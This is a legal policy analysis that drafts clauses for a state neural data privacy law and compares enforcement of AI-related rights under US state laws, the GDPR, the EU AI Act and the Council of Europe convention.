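SB 2994 comes close, since it covers both the central and peripheral nervous systems, and its confidentiality rule extends to information derived from the data, such as an attention score. But it excludes "motor activity", which gives wristband makers an easy defence. HB 5179 has a worse problem. It counts a device as neural only if the device can modify how the nervous system responds, so a headband that only records sleep might not qualify. Vermont's original bill had a similar flaw, since its consent rules applied only to devices that let people interact with a computer "by means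 of brain activity only".

Victory objects to broad definitions because the nervous system takes part in nearly everything the body does. Under some definitions, even typing or moving a mouse could produce neural data, and requiring consent for every keystroke would be unworkable. The word "measuring" removes much of this problem, because a keyboard records which keys a person pressed, not what her nerves did.

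Victory also has the opposite worry, that a narrow definition misses what people care about. Software can infer someone's emotions from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech, perhaps better than from a cheap headband. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* still advises legislators to leave such data out. It considers the data much less sensitive, and notes that all four states rejected the broader approach and that each kind of data has its own corporate interests opposing regulation. The political point is convincing, but the claim about sensitivity is doubtful if software can infer the same thing about the same person from either kind of data.

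The word "mental" in Vermont's text suggests that legislators wanted to protect more than nerve signals. A separate clause could require consent before anyone uses bodily data from any sensor to infer a person's emotions or thoughts. The EU's AI Act also restricts such inferences when it bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. If smartwatch makers defeated the clause on inferences, the one on neural data could still survive.

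**Who has the duty.** The next clause should describe companies by what they do:

> These duties apply to any person or organisation that collects, buys, analyses, sells or acts on neural data.

SB 2994 similarly covers organisations that collect, use or analyse the data. It also prohibits employers from making the use of neurotechnology a condition of employment. HB 5179 covers anyone who uses a device on people or helps them use it. That would include an employer who hands out headbands but could exclude a company that only buys the recordings.

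Borrowed text needs careful checking. SB 2994 avoids Montana's mistake about who must comply, but it still defines a "processor" (a contractor working for the company) as someone who handles *genetic* data, so a cloud provider that stores only brain recordings wouldn't qualify. A size threshold also needs checking against the state's population, as Vermont's shows.

**What the company must do.** This clause should list specific acts instead of a general duty to respect privacy:

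> The organisation must get a person's separate consent to collect her neural data, to use it for any further purpose and to share it with each named recipient. If she withdraws consent, it must, within 30 days, delete the data, instruct every recipient to delete it, and stop using any model that it trained on the data without valid consent.

The separate consents and named recipients come from SB 2994, and the 30 days and the notice to recipients come from HB 5179. Neither bill mentions trained models. Under SB 2994, people who agree to take part in clinical research lose the right to have their data destroyed, which keeps studies from losing data halfway through. A drafter who keeps that exception should limit it to studies approved by an ethics board, since a headset company could otherwise label product development as research. SB 2994 also lets a guardian consent for someone else, which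 answers part of the objection that has slowed Chile's bill.

**Who can sue.** This is the most disputed clause:

If an organisation breaches these duties when handling a person's neural data, that person may sue without proving further harm. They may recover either their actual loss or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The fixed sum is $2,500, or $15,000 if the breach was intentional or reckless. Repeated breaches of the same duty towards the same person count as one breach.

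The sums are from SB 2994, which lets any person "aggrieved" sue. Illinois courts have held that under BIPA this word covers people who suffered no harm beyond the violation itself. HB 5179 is stricter because it requires a person to have suffered damage. The court presumes damage of at least $10,000 if the company transferred her data unlawfully, but not if it only kept the data. A company that secretly stored recordings for years might therefore owe her nothing.

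SB 2994 allows damages "for each violation" and lacks the last sentence of the draft clause. If a court counted every night's sleep recording separately, one customer could claim $912,500 for a year of negligent breaches. Illinois had the same problem with fingerprint scans, and its legislature limited those claims in 2024, according to Ogletree Deakins.

The complaint that BIPA mostly benefits lawyers would apply here too. National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026) welcomed Vermont's decision to leave out private suits with "Sorry, Plaintiff's Bar". The limit of one payment per person partly answers this objection, but the clause allowing private suits may also prevent the law from passing. Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill that allowed private suits, Illinois's bills have stalled, and attorneys general or other public authorities enforce every neural data law now in effect.

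A drafter who can't immediately get consumers a right to sue could make Vermont's vague threat of such suits automatic. The law could let consumers sue from a fixed date unless the legislature has funded a data privacy unit in the attorney general's office by then. Legislators who dislike private suits would then have a reason to fund public enforcement.

**Who checks, and what a breach costs.** The last clause gives the attorney general a way to find breaches that customers can't see:

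> The organisation must keep a log of every recipient of neural data and give it to the attorney general on request. The attorney general may inspect any organisation without a complaint and may seek up to $10,000 for each person affected. The attorney general must also publish the number of complaints, inspections and penalties each year.

HB 5179 lets the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, but a court could fine a company at most $50,000 for a pattern of violations. Suppose a headset maker sells the recordings of 5,000 customers for $20 each. It earns $100,000, so even if it were sure to be fined $50,000, it would still profit unless customers also sued. If the maximum were $10,000 per person, the fine could reach $50 million, which would cancel out the expected gain even if the company had only a 1-in-500 chance of paying it.

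## AI rights in Europe and the United States, tested

Vermont's council still has to work out what a neurological right requires of a company, a task that legislators dealing with automated decisions faced much earlier. EU law has given people some protection from fully automated decisions since a 1995 directive. The newer texts mostly make similar promises: people can learn that a program made a decision about them, learn why, and ask a human to review it. They differ mainly in who must provide these things and what happens if nobody does.

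### The White House blueprint

The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, by Nelson and colleagues, has five principles. Competition Policy International's *The US Publishes AI Bill of Rights* lists them as safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems. The Blueprint is non-binding and names no duty-holder, so the other four tests cannot be applied.

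Some of its ideas reached federal agencies. In March 2024, a White House budget office memo told agencies to notify people when AI had influenced a decision against them and, where practicable, to have a person reconsider it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memo in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memo in April. The new version still tells agencies to test high-impact systems before use and to give affected people a way to appeal.

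So part of the blueprint's content survived under a president who rejected its approach, but only as an instruction within the executive branch. Any president can withdraw that instruction, and benefit claimants cannot enforce it in court. The instruction may also owe little to the blueprint, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that officials must hold a hearing before cutting off welfare payments.

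### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado went further in 2024 with the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, which required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could agree only on a delay until June. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, so the original law never took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

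Colorado's replacement law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It focuses instead on procedural rights for individuals.

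Suppose a company in Denver uses a program to rank job applicants. It must tell them beforehand, though a prominent notice on its careers page is enough. If the ranking materially influences a rejection, the company has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the program's part in it. The applicant can then find out which program it was, who developed it and what kinds of data it used. The applicant can also correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

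If the program ranked her low because it misread her employment dates, she can have the dates corrected. But the right to correction excludes scores and predictions, so if the program ranked her low because it penalizes career breaks, she depends on human review. The act defines that review well. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the program. But an employer with 5,000 applicants for one post will probably argue that reviewing them all isn't commercially reasonable.

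Colorado's law is harder to avoid than New York City's rules on hiring software. An employer that weighs a program's score equally with two other criteria is exempt in New York City but probably covered in Colorado, where a score counts if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Colorado's law also has no size threshold, but it exempts most decisions by hospitals and other health care providers, and it treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate insurance law.

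Developers owe the applicant very little, but they must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. Vendors with more bargaining power commonly use such contracts to pass their liability to customers. If one of the two companies is bankrupt, the applicant may not receive her full compensation, because the act doesn't make each company liable for the whole amount.

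Only the attorney general can enforce the new procedure. Colorado's consumer law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer separately, so an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe $20 million. Even a 1.3 percent chance of owing that much is an expected penalty of $260,000, far more than the notices would cost. But until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct any breach he thinks it can correct, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The expected penalty for a careless first offence is therefore close to zero.

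The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee, or about two days' work a week. The office has other staff who enforce consumer law, so it could do more than this, but the small sum suggests legislators expected few cases. From January 2028, the office must report each year how many cases it brought and how many companies it gave time to correct a breach. Like Vermont's attorney general, it doesn't have to report complaints.

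The Colorado Attorney General's office was still writing the detailed rules this autumn. Its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments until 26 October, about two months before the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding, and he is right, partly because Attorney General Phil Weiser's last term ends in January 2027. Job applicants face the same uncertainty because they cannot make Weiser's successor enforce the law.

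### California's rules and Florida's bill

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares California's new rules on automated decisions with Colorado's, which take effect on the same day. California's privacy agency gave people a stronger right, since a business must either let them opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But fewer people will have this right, because the rules apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, and only where the program substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply if a trained employee can interpret the score, considers the other evidence and has the power to decide differently.

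A company can therefore avoid California's rules by adding a competent human reviewer. The agency may have intended this, but someone would have to check that the reviewer does the job, and a rejected applicant can't. Companies also don't have to offer an opt-out from some hiring and admissions tools if the tools only assess ability and don't discriminate unlawfully.

Florida's legislators came close to enacting an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights." Florida Senate's *Committee Amendment, Bill No. SB 482* (2026) lists residents' rights, starting with a right to use AI to improve their lives and including rights to control their children's use of AI and to know whether they are talking to a human or a program. In Hohfeld's terms, the right to use AI is a privilege, which requires nothing of a chatbot company. The right to know is a claim, and it needs a rule that tells the company what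 to disclose. Martinez notes in *Mind the Gap* that the bill also created civil remedies, so it was more than a declaration.

The Florida Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights by 35 votes to 2, according to WUSF (2026), but the speaker of the House maintained that AI was a federal matter. The bill died on 13 March (LegiScan, *FL S0482*, 2026). In a special session in April, the Senate passed a refiled version by 37 votes to 1, but it again did not pass the House (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026).

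### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

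Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 harder to avoid. For years the word "solely" seemed to make avoiding it easy, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommended.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only general information, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the duty to explain would fall on the bank, which lacked the information SCHUFA held. A federal judge in California worried about a similar gap when Workday denied responsibility for rejecting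 job applicants.

The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a regulator can act against a scoring company without waiting for a rejected borrower to complain.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to learn which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complicated formula isn't an adequate explanation, though telling her how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she can see. Austrian law had generally allowed companies to refuse in such cases, but the court ruled that it could not.

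These are substantial improvements to a right that many people considered weak. The Austrian case also shows how long enforcement can take. An Austrian court ruled for the woman in 2019, and the case went to Luxembourg only because the authority responsible for enforcing that judgment decided the company had done enough. The dispute over a €10 phone contract lasted more than five years, and few people would persist that long.

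Drivers backed by an organisation did better. A British union of app drivers and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain them. When Uber didn't fully comply, another Dutch court made it pay €584,000 in accumulated daily penalties. The sum was small for Uber, but it was probably more than the information was worth to the company, and it grew with each day of delay.

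It is less clear whether SCHUFA's customers changed their behaviour. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of them didn't treat its score as the only decisive factor, in which case Article 22 wouldn't apply. In 2025 it announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria that people can check for themselves. The right should produce this kind of change, although consumer groups and the press were also putting pressure on the company. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could more easily claim that a contract requires an automated decision, even where a human could make the decision.

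### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI as a product. Companies that develop or use high-risk systems have to document, test and supervise them, and authorities check whether they do. Legislators added two rights for individuals near the end of the act.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similar effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, score borrowers and assess claims for public benefits.

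Article 86 is wider than Article 22 in one respect, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* reads it as covering decisions based mainly on the system's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, points out that it matters only where the GDPR gives a person no right to an explanation. After the SCHUFA ruling, that leaves mainly decisions in which a human also gave real weight to factors other than the system's output. Article 86 entitles the person to an explanation but, unlike Article 22, not to human review or a way to contest the decision.

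The duty falls only on the deployer. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for an explanation, but not the company that built the ranking software or the company that trained the model it uses. The employer can pass on only what its supplier has told it.

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone who thinks a company has broken the act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. The authority must take complaints into account, but the act sets no deadline for an answer and gives no specific right to challenge the authority in court if it does nothing. The GDPR gives complainants both a deadline and a right to go to court.

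The act's fines are large, but they don't clearly protect the right to an explanation. A company can owe up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for breaking other duties listed in Article 99. Those include a deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them. The list leaves out Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, so each member state sets its own penalty for refusing to explain. A company could therefore face a smaller penalty for withholding an explanation than for withholding the notice that would prompt someone to ask for one.

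#### The delayed timetable

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published on 24 July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the 16-month delay: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and testing bodies that the act requires. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. It's reasonable not to punish companies for ignoring standards that don't exist yet. But governments' own lateness also helped to justify making the people the rules protect wait longer, and nobody could sue a government in time to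 prevent it.

The amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, applies that date to everything not listed as an exception, and Article 86 isn't listed. But the amendments postponed the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk. A person who asks for an explanation today can argue that her right already applies, and the company can reply that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. No court has ruled on this yet. The act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new rules apply, unless their design is significantly changed, so employers who keep old software may never owe an explanation under it.

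One change to the EU AI Act should make it easier to enforce. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments now let the European Commission's AI Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as with most well-known chatbots. This avoids the GDPR's dependence on Ireland's regulator, but it concentrates the risk of political pressure in one institution. That pressure could come, for instance, from a US government that objects to European fines.

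#### The withdrawn liability directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue for compensation. Under existing law, claimants usually have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused their loss, which is hard when the evidence is inside a company's software. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a proven fault had caused the system's harmful output.

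Business groups argued that the directive duplicated other rules, and governments disagreed about whether they needed it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have especially helped rejected job applicants by giving European judges an explicit power to demand technical records, although privileged ones like Workday's bias tests might have stayed secret.

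A revised EU law on defective products partly fills the gap. From 9 December 2026 it covers software, including AI, and it has similar rules on disclosure and presumptions. But it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination or unfair loan refusals. Someone injured by a medical AI system will therefore have a much better claim than someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system.

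### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Article 14 requires states to make effective remedies available when AI systems violate human rights. States must ensure that information about significant systems is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected, in enough detail for them to contest a decision. They must also let people complain to a competent authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards and, where appropriate, notice that a person is dealing with an AI system.

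These provisions resemble the best parts of the other instruments, but the convention gives nobody a direct claim against a company. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Negotiators adopted this compromise partly because the United States didn't want the treaty to bind private companies.

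The declarations made so far show how much the choice can matter. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations mainly through the AI Act. It ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and postponed the most relevant part of the AI Act less than two months later.

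As of October, the EU was the only one of the convention's 21 signatories to have ratified it. The others include the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, before it takes effect. It will have no court of its own. The parties will meet to discuss their reports, and people will still need a national law to sue. Someone in a member state might persuade the European Court of Human Rights to use the convention when it interprets older rights, such as the right to private life. That would probably help them more than the convention's own procedures.

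### Laws on frontier developers

Some American states instead impose duties directly on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and give the general public no rights under these laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high computing threshold. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could once quietly drop a promise like those in its framework, but now it breaks the law if it doesn't follow them, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

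New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour reporting deadline and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

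All three laws make it very clear who must comply, since only a handful of companies qualify. The penalties are the weakest part. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. Suppose such a company earns $10 million by releasing a model a month early, before finishing the promised tests. The fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company.

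The American laws may still influence developers in other ways. Investors or customers could sue a developer over a false statement in its published framework, and incident reports give state officials information they would not get from complaints. Illinois's audits could do more than either, depending on who chooses and pays the auditors. If developers choose and pay them, the state will need to repeat some of the tests itself, as the researchers did with factories in Gujarat.

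SB 53 does give one group a right to sue. Employees who assess or manage safety risks can do so if the developer punishes them for reporting a serious danger. The group is small, but its members are among the few people who could know about a hidden breach.

| Instrument | Who owes the duty? | Who can sue? | Will a court act? | Will a regulator look? | Does the remedy cost more than the breach gains? |
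|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House blueprint | Nobody | Nobody | No | No | No remedy |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Deployers, and developers only towards deployers | Attorney general | Only if he sues | With very little extra staff | Yes on paper, but a company can correct most first breaches |
| California's rules on automated decisions, from January 2027 | Larger businesses that let a program decide | Privacy agency and attorney general | Only if they act | Yes, through a specialized agency | Perhaps, since penalties apply per violation |
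| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision, including some scoring companies | Individuals, often with an organisation's help | Yes, but slowly | Yes, though fines are rare | For large companies, if the regulator fines them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of listed high-risk systems | Probably individuals, under national law | Untested | Many authorities are not ready | Depends on the country |
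| Council of Europe convention | States | Nobody under the convention itself | Only through national law | States review each other's reports | No |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers | The state, and some employees over retaliation | Only if someone on that short list sues | Through reports, and audits in Illinois | No, at $1 million a violation |

GDPR Article 22 is the only instrument here that an ordinary person has used to win in court. It is also the oldest, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

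### The case for a right to contest

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the fullest case for individual rights in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Urban later chaired the board of the agency that wrote California's rules. Kaminski and Urban argue that people should be able to challenge significant AI decisions for much the same reasons that courts give people a hearing. The person affected often knows facts that the system got wrong, so letting her object is an easy way to find errors. It also treats her as someone who deserves an answer, and makes it harder for a company to use its power without justifying its decisions.

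Lawmakers can spell out the procedure or leave it to a general standard, and they can give people a substantive ground for winning or only a chance to object. American law spells out the procedure for disputing a credit card bill. A customer who reports a billing error in time doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the bank investigates, and the bank has a fixed deadline. Colorado's act sets deadlines for the first explanation but not for the review, and wrong data is the only ground on which the reviewer must decide for a rejected applicant.

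A Michigan case shows that people can win compensation by contesting automated decisions, but also how much harm those decisions can do first. Between 2013 and 2015, a state computer system accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Officials later reviewed some 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Claimants sued in 2015. The state's highest court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. A complaints process with a competent reviewer could have exposed the error within weeks, because so many of the accused knew they had done nothing wrong.

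### The case against relying on individuals

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, argued in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) that rights of this kind ask too much of people. A person who deals with hundreds of organisations can't request, understand and correct the data each of them holds. Even if she did, she would see only her own file. Solove would keep such rights in a supporting role and have the law restrict what companies may do, whether or not anyone complains.

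American health insurance provides some evidence for his view. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed about 44 percent of the denials that patients did appeal. Those patients probably had better cases than the rest, so the 44 percent figure can't be applied to all denials. But even if only 5 percent of all denials were mistaken, most of the mistakes would have gone uncorrected, although patients had a legal right to appeal and often had a doctor's help and a lot of money at stake.

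In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He concluded from experiments and field studies that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to a system when it is wrong or override it when it is right, sometimes in ways that increase racial disparities. A human reviewer can then make a bad system look acceptable and give its developer someone else to blame. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works.

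Michigan's figures support him too. Officials also reviewed fraud cases in which staff had taken some part, and found that about 44 percent of the accusations were wrong. Human involvement was associated with fewer errors, but that error rate would still be unacceptable in a court.

Green's criticism applies most strongly to reviewers who check a steady stream of recommendations. It applies less to someone who examines a single case because the affected person has pointed out a specific mistake, and who has evidence the system never had. Colorado's definition of meaningful review is closer to this second kind, if employers follow it. California lets a company avoid its rules by placing a reviewer in the ordinary process, the arrangement that Green's evidence suggests is least reliable.

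### Which harms an individual right can reach

An individual right works best when a decision harms an identifiable person, she knows about it, and the mistake is visible in her own case. Examples include a false fraud accusation and a loan refusal based on someone else's debts.

An individual right to an explanation is poorly suited to detecting discrimination. Suppose a hiring program passes 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and the two groups are equally qualified. Of 100 women who apply, it rejects 60, but it would have rejected only 50 at the men's rate. None of the 60 can tell from an explanation of her own case whether she was one of the ten rejected because of the difference. Finding the pattern requires everyone's results, which a regulator, an auditor or a class action can obtain. Colorado dropped the legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and kept the individual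 procedure, although individuals are least able to detect this harm.

Rights are even harder to enforce against small harms spread over many people. If a chatbot makes millions of users slightly more dependent on it, no decision triggers a notice or an explanation, and no single user loses enough to justify a lawsuit. Fixed damages per person, as under Illinois's biometric law, can make such a case worthwhile, but only if the legislature can define the violation precisely. Excessive influence is much harder to define than collecting a fingerprint without written consent.

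Individual rights don't protect people from catastrophic risk. Before a disaster, hardly anyone can show the harm that standing usually requires. A right to an explanation doesn't help either, because the danger is in what a model might do later or how someone might use it. After a disaster, survivors could sue under ordinary law, but a developer can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages does least to prevent the largest disasters. The public therefore has to rely on duties that apply before anything goes wrong and on officials who enforce them.
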